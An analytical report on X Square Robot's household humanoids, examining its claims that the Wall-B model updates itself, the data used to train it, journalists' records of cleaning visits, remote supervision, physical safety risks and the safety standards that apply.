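The recordings then need filtering, because people make movements that a robot can't. Software discards badly blurred images and thins out stretches where nothing moves. For each recorded hand position, it works out which joint angles would put the robot's hand in the same place, a calculation called inverse kinematics. If the arm would have to bend past its limits or risk hitting the robot's own body, the software removes that segment. Finally, a real robot repeats a random sample of the movements without using its cameras to correct them. Up to 85% of the data passes the checks.

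The main experiment compared different mixtures of recordings across five tasks. The mixture ratios are based on the number of episodes, each a single recorded demonstration, rather than on hours.

| Training data | Cost, if one robot episode costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 500 robot episodes | 500 |
| 500 robot-free episodes and 50 robot episodes | 75 |
| 500 robot-free episodes and 500 robot episodes | 525 |

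With the cheapest mixture, WALL-OSS folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and picked up bananas in 75%, the same rates as with 500 robot episodes. Wang and colleagues report that, overall, this mixture equalled or came close to the robot-only results. The largest mixture raised success at putting a flower in a vase from 50% to 75%.

The 10:1 mixture cuts costs by a factor of about seven. The factor of twenty given in the paper's summary covers only the robot-free episodes. The 500 robot-free episodes cost as much as 25 robot episodes, and adding the 50 robot episodes brings the total to 75, or 15% of the cost of 500 robot episodes.

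The experiment also did not include a model trained on only the 50 robot episodes, which would show how much the robot-free ones contributed. In a separate test, WALL-OSS grasped a banana 75% of the time after training on 500 robot-free episodes and no robot episodes. If the two banana tests were alike, the 50 robot episodes made no difference to that task. The matching scores may also be partly due to luck. A score of 87.5% is seven successes in eight. If there were only eight attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 60% would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

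After training on 2,000 episodes of flower arranging recorded without a robot, WALL-OSS succeeded 70% of the time with the robot at a height of 0.4 m and 60% at 0.45 m, a height it had not trained at. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wearers' natural movements, which varied the camera's height and angle. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with a model trained on data from fixed cameras.

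With this equipment, the company has recorded more than 2,000 hours of data covering 3,000 tasks, the equivalent of about 670 three-hour home visits. But Wang and colleagues list moving around in homes and factories as future work, so their results mostly concern tabletop tasks.

### From grippers to hands and video

In September 2026, X Square Robot presented TwinDEX, a matching pair of three-fingered hands. A person wears one to record demonstrations, and the other goes on the robot. Because the hands match, the robot can use the recorded finger movements with little adjustment. According to company figures reported by 赵 (2026) in *自变量发布灵巧操作手TwinDEX 行业首次实现“零真机数据驱动灵巧操作*, collecting data this way is 5.3 times as efficient as teleoperation, and the recordings can replace almost 100% of the teleoperated data in training. If that holds for housework, even the 50 robot episodes in the XRZero-G0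 mixture would be unnecessary. Replacing teleoperated data will probably be harder for handling a slippery glass than a block, and the company's figures come without a list of tasks.

Ordinary video is easier still to collect. The newspaper article *让机器人越用越聪明* (经济日报, 2026) describes Zeva-Ego, a model that came from a project at Tsinghua University and learned from more than 100,000 hours of first-person video. Its developers say four to five hours of such video are worth one hour of robot data. At that rate, a robot's month in a home is worth about 960 to 1,200 hours of video, which 40 people filming eight hours a day could produce in less than four days. Homes with robots in them are therefore an inefficient source of ordinary demonstrations, and their value to X Square Robot depends mostly on the failures and corrections they provide.

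### What self-updating would require

According to 环球网, X Square Robot says the most fundamental difference between Wall-B and existing VLAs is that Wall-B updates itself. The company says other robots typically stop and report an error after a failure, whereas Wall-B keeps learning without new data from people or returning to the laboratory. Wang Hao compared this to learning to use chopsticks, where the hand adjusts slightly after every drop.

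Trying again and learning are different things. Write θ for the network's parameters and h for its record of the last few minutes. The robot's next action chunk is then

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = f_θ(o, ℓ, h)

If a grasp fails, h changes, and the robot may try a different grip even though θ stays the same. The robot loses what it learned from the failure once h is gone. The lasting learning that the company describes changes θ, as training does. A robot that drops a cup and picks it up on the second try has therefore not shown that it will do better tomorrow.

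The robot has to recognise its successes to learn from them, and this method is least reliable on the chores where it most needs to improve. Suppose it judges each result correctly 90% of the time. If it succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts at a chore, it will store 54 real successes and four failures that it mistook for successes. If it succeeds in only ten, it will store nine of each, so half of the examples it learns from will be wrong.

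The robot also has to work out which movements led to the success, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose it hangs up a coat on the third try. If it learns from the whole recording, it may learn to repeat the two failed attempts as well. If it learns only from the last attempt, it may miss that the coat stayed up because an earlier attempt had turned the collar the right way round.

Training a model on a new task can also damage its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the same parameters serve many tasks. In *HOST* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues from X Square Robot and two Beijing universities took models that could already do seven tasks and trained them further on 50 demonstrations of a new one. WALL-OSS kept 43% of its earlier success rate on the old tasks, and π0.5 kept 20%. At 43%, a robot that used to succeed in 80 of 100 attempts would succeed in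 about 34. These results contradict a 2025 Fox News report, *This humanoid robot learns on the job*, which said that WALL-OSS solves catastrophic forgetting.

The 2025 claim may have referred to something narrower, such as keeping a VLM's knowledge of images and language while it learns to move. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings with new ones, much as NEO-VLA kept its understanding of images when its training included questions about them. To do this, a robot that updates itself in somebody's flat would need its own stock of old recordings or a connection to a company computer that has them.

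Someone should also check each update before the robot uses it around people. After 300 trials without an accident, testers could be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 1% per trial. Meeting even that standard for 100 robots that each updated themselves every night would take 30,000 trials a night. Simulators such as X2Real can run many trials quickly, but they are poor at detecting rare accidents. It would be more practical to pool the lessons from all the robots, train one new model and test it thoroughly before sending it out. That would be slower than learning on the spot, and it would require engineers again.

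### Where people come in

Wang Qian told Zhao and other reporters that the robots send back data and learn while they work, so there is no fixed update cycle. Wang Hao added that the robot first tries a job by itself, people help with the parts it can't do, and the model then improves immediately. If that is right, the claim that nobody feeds in new data is false, because a person who takes over and finishes the job is providing a new demonstration. The claim that no engineer retrains the robot could still be true.

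By June, the language was more cautious. 梁 (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, writes that Wall-B can try to adjust its strategy after a failure and use its successes and failures to guide its next action. But the article also says that feedback from homes will feed into the "next round" of improvements, and that problems found there will influence hardware design, data collection and training. Every robot company that learns from its customers uses feedback this way, and doing so doesn't require a model that changes its own parameters.

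X Square Robot says that raw camera images never leave the robot, so either the robot does the training itself or the company trains on images that the robot has masked first. Training on the robot would need a powerful computer. A model with 4 billion parameters, the size of Wall-OSS-0.5, takes about 8 GB of memory to run at the usual precision, but about 64 GB for standard training of all its parameters. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters need much less. The company has not said which approach Wall-B uses.

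### HOST and learning from one video

HOST avoids most of these problems by not changing the model's parameters. A person films themselves doing a task once, and the robot uses the video as a guide. The *HOST* paper calls the usual cycle of collecting demonstrations and retraining "self-defeating" because it weakens skills the robot already has. That criticism is awkward for X Square Robot, which advertises a robot that rewrites its own parameters.

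If the video shows somebody putting a towel in a drawer, HOST first estimates how far the robot has got. For example, the drawer may be open but the towel still on the table. HOST then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next if it follows the video, and works out the movements that would produce those images. It repeats this cycle until the towel is in the drawer.

The difficult part is matching the video to the robot's progress. A person might spend a fifth of the video opening the drawer, while the robot spends half its time doing so. In training, HOST therefore matches recordings by how much of the task is complete rather than by elapsed time. This reduced the average matching error from 0.079 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system succeeded in 21% of attempts at new tasks when the model received the whole video at once. That rose to 45% when the model received only the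 part that matched the robot's progress, and to 62% when training also tied its predictions to what happened next in the video.

Another comparison suggests that predicting images makes a robot better at its job, which WALL-WM's experiments left open. Adding image prediction to HOST raised its success rate from 43% to 55%, and deriving the movements from the predicted images raised it to 62%. These results support X Square Robot's general interest in prediction, although HOST is a different model from Wall-B.

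Chen and colleagues tested HOST on two table-mounted arms, with 20 attempts at each of 50 new tasks. On the tasks they used to compare methods, HOST succeeded 62% of the time from a single video. WALL-OSS reached 56% after training on 50 robot demonstrations per task, and the best model that received only a written instruction reached about 17%. HOST's success rate fell by one percentage point when the lighting changed, four with unfamiliar objects, six in a new scene and nine when a person moved an object during the task.

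HOST acquires a skill in 29 seconds on average, roughly the time it takes to record the video, whereas collecting 50 demonstrations and retraining took at least four hours. HOST can learn this quickly only because it had already trained on 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 human videos. The company calls it "training-free", but that applies only to adding a new skill.

HOST keeps each video with the instruction and a picture of the starting scene, so it can find the video when someone asks for the same task again. This leaves old skills intact, but the robot doesn't get better with practice. If it fails at a task 38% of the time, it will keep failing about as often unless someone provides a better video. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a growing collection may contain tasks that HOST can't tell apart. If two people in a household fold the same towels differently and both say "fold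 the towels", the robot may follow the wrong video. Video also doesn't show how hard to press, so HOST has the problem with touch that Brooks described.

The Tsinghua project behind Zeva-Ego also promises robots that keep improving after deployment. It calls its method in-context causal learning, which suggests that the robot keeps new experience in the model's input, as HOST does, and leaves the parameters unchanged. However, 经济日报's report gives results only for learning from human video before deployment, and none for learning afterwards.

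### Testing whether Wall-B updates itself

Neither the launch reports nor X Square Robot's list of models and tools includes a test in which Wall-B updates itself. DIGITIMES describes a more recent conference demonstration in which Wall-B controlled a five-fingered hand that opened a box and took out a fan, with the box partly blocking its view. The handling was impressive, but the demonstration doesn't show whether Wall-B can improve by learning from its own attempts.

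The company could test self-updating fairly simply with two identical robots running Wall-B. It would first measure their success at one new chore and 20 familiar ones. Both robots would practise the new chore for a week without human help, but only one could update its parameters. The company would then clear both robots' short-term memory and measure all 21 chores again. If the claim is true, the robot that could update itself should do better than the other at the new chore and no worse at the familiar ones.

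## What the robots have done in real homes

X Square Robot's machines began working in customers' homes in March 2026, a month before the company presented Wall-B. The company calls this deployment, but people use that word both for a robot that visits for an afternoon and for one that a family owns. It helps to separate three degrees:

- **A supervised visit:** the robot arrives with staff, works for a few hours and leaves with them.
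- **A stay:** the robot lives with a household for some weeks, and then the company takes it back.
- **A household product:** a family buys or rents the robot for as long as it likes and uses it with no staff in the room.

Visiting a home tests whether the robot can cope with a room it has never seen, while living there for weeks also tests whether it can put the same toys away every evening and whether the family still asks it to in the fourth week. Wear becomes a problem mainly when the robot is a household product, because an engineer on a visit can fix a loose part on the spot.

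X Square Robot's robots make supervised visits to homes through its cleaning service with 58.com and stay in homes through its X Family Member Program. Neither scheme makes the robot a household product, but a longer deployment doesn't prove that a robot is more capable. The American company 1X takes orders from households for a humanoid called Neo, which, according to Fortune (2026), sometimes falls over and still needs a lot of human help.

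### The cleaning service

X Square Robot (2026) announced its home-cleaning service on 18 March, in Shenzhen only, and later added Beijing. Customers book a three-hour clean by a professional cleaner and a Quanta X1 Pro robot. According to the company's 2 April press release, *Real Home Robot Maids Are Here* (2026), the cleaner handles the jobs that need judgement, while the robot wipes surfaces, organises items and collects debris on its own. In the release, robotics researcher Chris Paxton says he likes the arrangement because it lets a robot's autonomy grow from 70% to 90% to 99%. This is a sensible way to introduce an unfinished machine, since the customer gets a clean flat however much the robot does. Paxton's percentages are only an illustration, and the company gave no figure for the robot's actual share of the work.

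Shenzhen Daily's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes an early visit to the home of Chen Guo in the city's Bao'an district. The robot put away shoes, tidied tabletops, cleared toys from the floor and returned books from the sofa to the bookcase. It also wiped surfaces and cleaned the cat's litter box. In the bedroom, the robot and a human cleaner each took a corner of the duvet and folded it together. Finally, it replaced the bin liners and carried the rubbish to the door.

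That is a lot for three hours. The article doesn't report any times, dropped objects or interventions, and it doesn't mention a reporter being in the flat. Its photograph came from Chen.

### How many households

Another Bao'an resident told Shenzhen Daily that the earliest free slot was 1 April, 12 days after the article appeared. The newspaper took this as a sign that demand was outpacing supply. By the Wall-B launch on 21 April, the company said it had served just over 50 homes, or about one and a half a day since the service began. At that rate, a 12-day queue is about 18 bookings, so the wait was probably due more to a shortage of robots than to a rush of customers.

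The pace then doubled to about three homes a day. Lim (2026), in *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, gives the company's figure of nearly 200 homes by early June. AFP reported at about the same time that around 200 households had booked the service. Some of those households may not have used the robot, because, as 梁 explains, a customer can refuse to have it switched on. The two totals are so close that both may come from the company.

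The robots reached about 200 homes in under three months. That is a respectable trial, but Gasgoo's launch report was generous in calling it "large-scale". X Square Robot said in its April release that 58.com serves tens of millions of households, so the robots had reached at most one in 50,000 of them.

The company's June funding announcement, the interview 温沐夏 published in August and 止戈见闻's November column contain no newer count, so it is unclear how much the total has grown since June.

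### A visit in Beijing

AFP photographed one of the cleaning service's robots in a Beijing flat on 21 May, four days before robots running Wall-B were due in homes. The service was still using WALL-AS in April, so the robot was almost certainly running that model, and its work doesn't show how well Wall-B performs.

An engineer, Hu Bowen, helped the robot into the flat, where it used its cameras to look for places to tidy. While the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees, the robot picked up rubbish and folded clothes lying on a sofa. To fold a pair of dark grey trousers, it gripped them with its claws and raised its upper body until the fabric hung taut, then laid them flat and folded them neatly in half. This took several minutes, and AFP compared it to a child folding clothes for the first time.

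Lin, 56, said the robot had "reduced the workload a bit", since she used to do everything herself. She was not worried about her job. "After all, it's a robot," she said. The customer, Tan Pei, works in advertising and had booked the service out of curiosity. She called the robot imperfect but was surprised that it folded the trousers "quite well".

The two people best placed to judge reacted favourably, but neither quantified how much the robot helped. AFP doesn't report how many garments the robot folded or whether it dropped any.

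### A visit in Shenzhen

Lim, a journalist at Singapore's *Straits Times*, signed up for the service and kept a fuller record. Her robot, a Quanta X1 Pro, came with a housekeeper she calls Aunty Tan and a young engineer who declined to give his name. The robot worked only in the living area. The engineer told her it was mostly autonomous but would need help if it got stuck.

| Chore | What happened |
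|---|---|
| Straightening two dining chairs | The robot gripped the legs and pushed both chairs into place |
| Putting two pairs of shoes on a rack | It dropped one pair, adjusted its grip and succeeded on the second try |
| Folding four pieces of laundry | It folded and stacked all four, but the trousers and the cardigan each slipped off the couch once |
| Clearing rubbish from tabletops | It threw away a sweet wrapper and a folded leaflet, in two separate trips, and left an empty medicine box |
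| Wiping the dining table | It made wiping motions with a damp cloth, ignored the bottle of detergent and left breadcrumbs behind |
| Taking the full bag out of the bin | The bag got stuck, and the engineer finished the job |

The robot completed four of the six chores. Its second attempt at the shoes is the kind of recovery that X Square Robot advertises. Leaving the medicine box was a reasonable mistake, because a camera can't see whether a closed box is empty, and throwing away somebody's tablets would have been worse.

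A list of chores can mislead. A robot that moves a cloth back and forth across a table has wiped it in one sense, but a person would still have to wipe it again. Lim notes that wiping the table was not a chore the robot usually did, but the company's April release had listed wiping surfaces among the robot's standard jobs.

The laundry shows how slow the robot was. The trousers and the cardigan took nearly nine minutes each, and the two blouses took about half that:

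9 + 9 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 27 minutes

The robot took 27 minutes to fold four garments, about 15% of its 180-minute visit. At that rate, it would have folded about 27 garments in the full three hours. If a person needs 30 seconds per garment, the robot saved Aunty Tan two minutes of work.

The robot's slowness matters less when a person is doing other chores at the same time. In the same three hours, Aunty Tan washed the dishes, cleaned the kitchen, scrubbed the toilet, mopped the floor, folded the remaining laundry and wiped the surfaces that the robot hadn't. "Look at the robot, what did it really do?" she asked. The engineer also spent the whole visit watching the robot, so the visit took six hours of human labour instead of the three an ordinary clean takes.

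The engineer also had to intervene at least five times. He got the robot over the raised threshold at the front door, twice fixed a wire that had come loose on its arm, adjusted its unreliable internet connection and removed the rubbish bag. Only removing the bag was clearly part of a chore. A better model might have loosened the bag first or asked for help sooner, but it could not have fixed the wire. On this visit, at least, the robot's hardware was less ready than Wang Qian had suggested at the launch.

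Lim doesn't say which model this robot was running. Lim wrote in an article dated 8 June that the visit took place "last week", so it probably happened after 25 May. The company had planned to update its cleaning robots in late May, so this one could have been running either Wall-B or WALL-AS. The visit is therefore good evidence about the service, but it can't be counted for or against Wall-B.

### Favourable and critical accounts

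The most favorable accounts of the service mostly list chores. In *Guangdong-developed robotic housekeeper rolls out*, Huang says the robot folds clothes, tidies desks, sorts shoe cabinets, changes rubbish bags, cleans litter boxes, waters plants, runs errands and walks pets. The article gives no success rates or times. If the reporters saw or checked what they describe, this article and Shenzhen Daily's report are evidence that the robot can do various jobs at least some of the time.

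Critical accounts describe more failures. In 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026), users describe a robot that took several minutes to work out a simple movement at a desk and couldn't find the shoe cabinet. The article also says the robot could take half an hour to do what a cleaner does in a minute. These stories are second-hand, and people tend to retell the worst ones, but they are consistent with the Straits Times visit. When 温沐夏 asked about complaints that the robot was slow and noisy, Gan Ruyi of X Square Robot agreed that both had room for improvement.

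Chan (2026), in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, quotes Yang Ning, who makes social media content in Beijing and had tried a cleaning service that paired a robot with a human cleaner. She found it "amazing" to watch the robot sort shoes at her door, but thought it was inefficient and "a bit too big" for a small home. Chan doesn't name the service, but the description matches the one from 58.com.

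Many of the accounts of success and failure are compatible, since a robot may change a half-empty bin liner in one flat and fail with an overfull bag in another. For the same reason, a list of chores it has done is a poor guide to how the next visit will go.

Accounts differ on who comes to the home with the robot. Shenzhen Daily mentions only a cleaner. In April, Wang Qian told 赵 and other reporters that company staff were hardly needed on site any more, and that a typical visit involved one cleaner and one robot, with remote help available. But an engineer was present in Beijing on 21 May and in Shenzhen around the start of June. On 6 June, 梁 wrote that a cleaner, a robot and an engineer normally arrive together, with the engineer there for support and safety. Her article is good evidence on this point because it is otherwise sympathetic to the company.

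People also disagree about what the service is for. AFP calls such services largely a way for companies to gather data and a novelty for curious customers. Gan rejected a similar suggestion, telling 温沐夏 that the service is for real users with real needs and also helps the company find out what the robot can't do. Both descriptions fit, because customers did get their homes cleaned, but the human cleaner did most of the work in the visit documented in the most detail.

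### Whether the company kept its 35-day promise

In April, X Square Robot promised to send a "first batch" of robots running Wall-B into homes on 25 May, 环球网 reported. Robots were already visiting homes when it made the promise, so only the batch running Wall-B would be new.

X Square Robot's funding announcement of 29 June is the main evidence that something new did begin. In it, the company said the X Family Member Program started in May and described the robots as "household companions". The company probably used the April application form to recruit families for these home stays.

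The announcement doesn't give the number of households, the start date, the type of robot or the chores. It describes Wall-B and the programme in separate passages and doesn't state that the programme's robots run Wall-B. A month-long stay that began on 25 May would have ended several days before the announcement, so the company could have reported at least one family's experience.

Whether the company kept its word depends on which version of the promise one checks:

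| Version of the promise | Evidence | Whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Robots work in homes by 25 May | Yes, and they had done so since March | The company, AFP and Shenzhen Daily |
| Robots move in with families in May | Probably, in unknown numbers | The company alone |
| Those robots run Wall-B | Likely, but without direct confirmation | The company's plans from April |
| Anyone can order a robot in the 58.com app | Yes, in two cities, though not necessarily one running Wall-B | Lim and AFP |
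| Robots do most of the housework from the first day | No, judging by the visit with the fullest record | Lim |

Wang Qian described the last version to 赵 and other reporters as a hope rather than a guarantee. The promise about Wall-B was firmer. The company had robots, volunteers and a public deadline, and installing a new model in an existing robot is far easier than building a new robot, so it probably put Wall-B into at least a few homes around the promised time. However, the company didn't specify the size of the "first batch", which could be as small as one home, and no outside observer has described a robot's stay.

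Huang's name for the household robot, "WALL-B", doesn't settle the matter either, because the article traces the robot's service back to March.

### Home robots by late 2026

In an August interview, Gan spoke of the cleaning service in the present tense, which suggests that it was still running. He said the company would not wait for perfect technology before entering homes, and that it needed to improve long-range planning, speed of movement, recovery from errors and adaptation to new surroundings. At a trade show that month, 温沐夏 watched the company's robots water plants, fold clothes and scoop cat litter. In November, 止戈见闻 wrote that Wang Qian's team still had to prove it could do housework.

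Other companies have tried longer deployments. *机器人进家* (胡, 2026), a July report for the business news outlet Yicai, describes 未来不远, a Shanghai company that rents out home robots by the month. A co-founder said more than 500 households were paying to use them. If that is accurate, the company had put robots in more than twice as many homes as X Square Robot had a month earlier, and kept them there longer. Its robots do lighter work, such as putting away toys, playing chess and topping up cat food. Two better-known companies at the same exhibition, Fourier and 千寻智能, said their housework displays were only demonstrations and that they had no plans yet to put robots in homes.

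GigaAI, from Wuhan, plans to place 100 humanoids in ordinary homes for free. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) gives a start date of the third quarter of 2026, but Lim reports that the robots would work in homes in 2027. Lim also reports that families with old people, children or pets will get priority.

Some developers think homes are the wrong place to begin. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026), a report in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, quotes Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, who calls the home the end point of a robot's development. He would train robots first in hotels and serviced apartments, which are also complex environments and where robots could send back data more easily. A hotel also has many nearly identical rooms in which a robot can practise. But no family lives in a hotel room, so a robot there would get little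 practice at working out whether a school bag was left on the floor for a reason or whose slippers are whose.

According to 龚, people in the industry expect robots that patrol the home, fetch things and do simple tidying to reach ordinary families in three to five years. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Lim that robots able to do most chores reliably without supervision are at least a decade away. The two forecasts are compatible because Stieler was describing much more capable robots. But he spoke in June, before robot benchmark scores jumped that autumn, so his estimate may prove too cautious.

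### What a proper trial would record

Figure, an American humanoid maker, has published results from something closer to a real test. 龚 reports that its robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes not used in its training, and completed the whole task about 56% of the time. Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied-AI centre at a Shenzhen research institute, told her that the result still needs independent verification and falls well short of commercial reliability, but shows real progress in handling unfamiliar places.

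The figure is informative because it covers a stated number of new homes and counts only complete tasks. But if each of the three chores had an independent 56% chance of success, all three would succeed in only about 18% of homes (0.56³).

A trial of Wall-B could start from the same design. X Square Robot would choose homes at random from all its applicants and publish how many dropped out. Before each visit, the company would record which robot and model version it was using, and the household would choose the chores. For each attempt, an observer would record whether the robot finished, how long it took and what it dropped or broke. The observer would also log each intervention by type, since lifting a robot over a threshold, repairing a wire and taking control remotely point to different weaknesses. The attempt with the rubbish bag in Lim's flat would count as a failure, even though the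 bag left the bin.

Success rates alone can't show whether the robot is useful. To test that, the observer could time all the human work, including the engineer's and any remote operator's, during visits to the same home with and without the robot, in random order. If the cleaner finished 20 minutes sooner but the engineer spent three hours watching, the robot would have added 160 minutes of labour. For the month-long stays, the company should also count the family's weekly requests to the robot. If requests fell from ten a day to one, that would suggest the novelty had worn off, even if the robot succeeded every time.

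Someone other than the company should evaluate how the robots perform in homes. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (人民日报海外版, 2026), a commentary in the same *People's Daily* edition, asks for patience with home robots, but also calls on companies to disclose what their products can't do and recommends third-party evaluation.

If an observer had recorded six chores in each of the first 200 homes, the 1,200 results would have been enough to measure the overall success rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. This assumes that results from the same home resemble each other slightly (ρ = 0.1 in the formula for household recordings), which would make them worth about 800 independent results. An engineer was already in the room on the visits that journalists described, so the only extra equipment needed would have been a form and a stopwatch.

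## Human supervision, safety and privacy in the home

A robot is autonomous at a given moment if its own software both decides what to do next and controls the motors. Autonomy in this sense comes and goes. A robot may pick up one shoe by itself and then need a person in an office across town to steer its arm to the other. Someone or something also has to detect mistakes, and the common ways of supervising a robot differ most in who does that:

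| Arrangement | Who decides and acts | Who has to detect a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by a person | A remote operator | The operator |
| Calls for help | The software, until it signals an operator | The software |
| Watched by an engineer in the room | The software, until the engineer steps in | The engineer |
| Left alone | The software | The software, or the family when they get home |

Customers can't always tell by watching a robot whether it is acting on its own or being controlled remotely by a person. 购机向导录's *旧金山机器人公司Tau Robotics保洁200元/小时，背后竟是真人远程操控？* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that charges $30 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid. Remote operators control most of the robot's fine movements, while AI helps with balance and walking.

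### Where X Square Robot's service fits

Yang Qian, X Square Robot's chief operating officer, contrasted the company's robots with conventional ones that depend on scripts or remote control, according to Shenzhen Government Online. But Wang Qian told reporters that when the robot detects that it can't do something, it signals remote staff, who take over, deal with the difficulty and hand control back to the AI. He compared this to Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service. The cleaner would mainly handle places the robot can't physically reach, such as narrow corridors.

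A weakness of this arrangement is that the software has to detect its own failures. If a robot puts the slippers in the kitchen, one of X Square Robot's own examples, its software may register the job as finished and not alert anyone. Either the customer would have to complain or remote staff would have to watch constantly, which would require a continuous video feed from the home.

In practice, the company has also had a person present during visits. When Yicai ordered a clean in May, a "human safety supervisor" came with the robot (Hu, 2026, *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*). Engineers also attended the visits that AFP and Lim described. The service is therefore best classed as supervised on site by an engineer, with remote help available if needed.

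Hu adds that a poor network connection can make the robot's movements shaky. If the robot computed all its movements on board, a weak signal would not obviously have this effect, so part of the model may run on a computer elsewhere, or a person may sometimes be steering. The robot would be much less autonomous if a person were steering, but in both cases it would be sending out information about the home as it worked.

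### Making "mostly autonomous" checkable

The engineer on Lim's visit called the robot mostly autonomous. Checking a claim like that requires counting how the robot's tasks turn out. Suppose a robot attempts 20 tasks in a three-hour visit. It finishes 14 by itself and four with help from a remote operator, who takes over six times in total, for four minutes each time. It gets the other two wrong without detecting the mistake.

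| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished unaided | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Tasks finished with or without help | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Time under software control | (180 − 24) / 180 | 87% |
| Interventions per hour | 6 / 3 | 2 |

A company could truthfully describe this visit as 70%, 87% or 90% successful or autonomous, but a family can use only the 70% figure to judge what to expect if nobody is available to help.

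Interventions per hour can also be misleading, because a robot that works half as fast but needs the same help per task will have half the rate. 金角财经 mentions a robot that got stuck near the front door for ten minutes. A delay like that isn't counted if nobody steps in, so each task also needs a time limit.

The same figures show how much supervision a fleet would need. Each robot in the example needs eight minutes of help per hour, so five robots would take up 40 minutes of one operator's hour, but their requests will overlap. If requests come independently, then while the operator is helping one robot, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs help is about 44% (1 − 0.867⁴). Any robot that does must wait, possibly in the middle of a task such as carrying a full glass.

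X Square Robot does not appear to publish any of these measures. The company acknowledged remote interventions in its launch release, as did Wang Qian in answers to reporters, but neither gave a rate. The company has had many opportunities to measure one, since the supervisor told Yicai in late May that the service had received more than 400 orders. The best outside figure comes from Lim's visit, during which there were at least five interventions in three hours, or about 1.7 an hour.

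### 1X's Neo

Neo, 1X's humanoid, is a useful comparison because buyers know about its human operators. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) explains that an owner who wants a complicated job done, such as cleaning the bathroom, has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. The session also helps train the robot. In a test by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, Neo did none of its tasks autonomously.

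Neo costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a six-month minimum that totals $2,994. The deposit is $200, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026).

It is less clear how many people have a Neo. In July, Mielnik expected it to reach American homes towards the end of 2026. By late October, *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) described it as shipping to homes in the United States, and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that it was on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. Neo is on sale, and deliveries may have begun, but "shipping" could mean ten robots or thousands.

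X Square Robot's customers can see the engineer in their living room, but they may not know when someone elsewhere is also watching or steering the robot. Telling customers about the remote operator gives them a chance to put away private papers such as bank letters first, but it doesn't make it harmless for a stranger to look around a bedroom.

### Pinching, dropping and falling

The obvious way to stop a robot from hurting someone's fingers is to give it a weak grip, but a weak grip drops things. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers by friction alone, each finger has to press with a force of at least

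N = mg / 2μ

Holding a 1.5 kg bottle with a fairly slippery surface (μ = 0.3) takes a grip force of about 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg bag of flour. The same force could hurt a child's finger. Touch sensors can help the robot grip only as hard as it needs to and stop when they detect something unexpected. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Neo's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

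A dropped object can do more damage than a bump from the arm. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and travels at half a metre a second, its energy is ½ × 4 × 0.5², or 0.5 joules. A 1 kg pan that falls from a 90 cm worktop lands with about 8.8 joules, nearly 18 times as much. Moving the arm slowly makes a bump much gentler but doesn't reduce the energy of a falling pan.

Robots can fall over too. Neo sometimes does, according to Merritt, although its soft body and slow movements should reduce the harm. The robot that Yicai ordered was 1.6 metres tall and moved on wheels. A robot on two legs has to keep balancing, whereas a wheeled robot normally stays upright when its motors stop. A wheeled robot can still tip over if it leans out with a heavy load or catches a wheel on a threshold.

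Children and pets add to these risks because they move suddenly and may be below the cameras' view. 龚 names children, pets and old people as the main reason a mistake in a home is so risky. Li's account of X Square Robot's application form mentions a question about pets but none about children. The *People's Daily* commentary on home robots notes that even bringing someone a glass of water involves recognising it, grasping it, avoiding obstacles, controlling force and handing it over. If each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would fail about one time in 20.

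An emergency stop limits the damage from some of these accidents. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots currently need human supervisors who can use one. But a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 50 cm if the supervisor takes a second to press the button. A remote supervisor also has to wait for the video to arrive. Stopping can itself cause harm, because a gripper that freezes with a finger inside it keeps squeezing, and a legged robot that loses power may collapse. A good stop function therefore has to do more than cut the power, and should let someone open the gripper by hand.

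Wang Qian plans to send one cleaner and one robot, with no engineer. This would leave the cleaner responsible for the emergency stop, even while working in another room. During a month-long stay, the family would be responsible for it unless an engineer also stayed in the home. The company should therefore show that the robot is safe without an engineer before it stops sending one, and good results from supervised visits are not enough to show this.

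### Whether safety standards exist

Yang also said in June that there were not yet recognised industry-wide safety standards, which is too strong if taken literally. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, in 2014. It covers mobile robots that work around people and addresses hazards including collisions, instability and wrong autonomous decisions. China adopted it in 2018 as GB/T 36530, which is recommended but not compulsory.

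ISO 13482 was published long before companies used large neural networks to control home robots. Measuring how hard a gripper squeezes is much easier than establishing what a network will do in an unfamiliar kitchen, or whether earlier test results still apply after an update. X Square Robot says Wall-B rewrites its own parameters, so a certificate for it could be out of date within a day.

More recent documents fill only part of this gap. In 2025, ISO issued a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, and the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310, which sets performance criteria for robots that assist people in connected homes. In February 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry released a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which includes a part on safety and ethics. A framework sets out which standards a country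 needs but doesn't specify how to test a particular robot.

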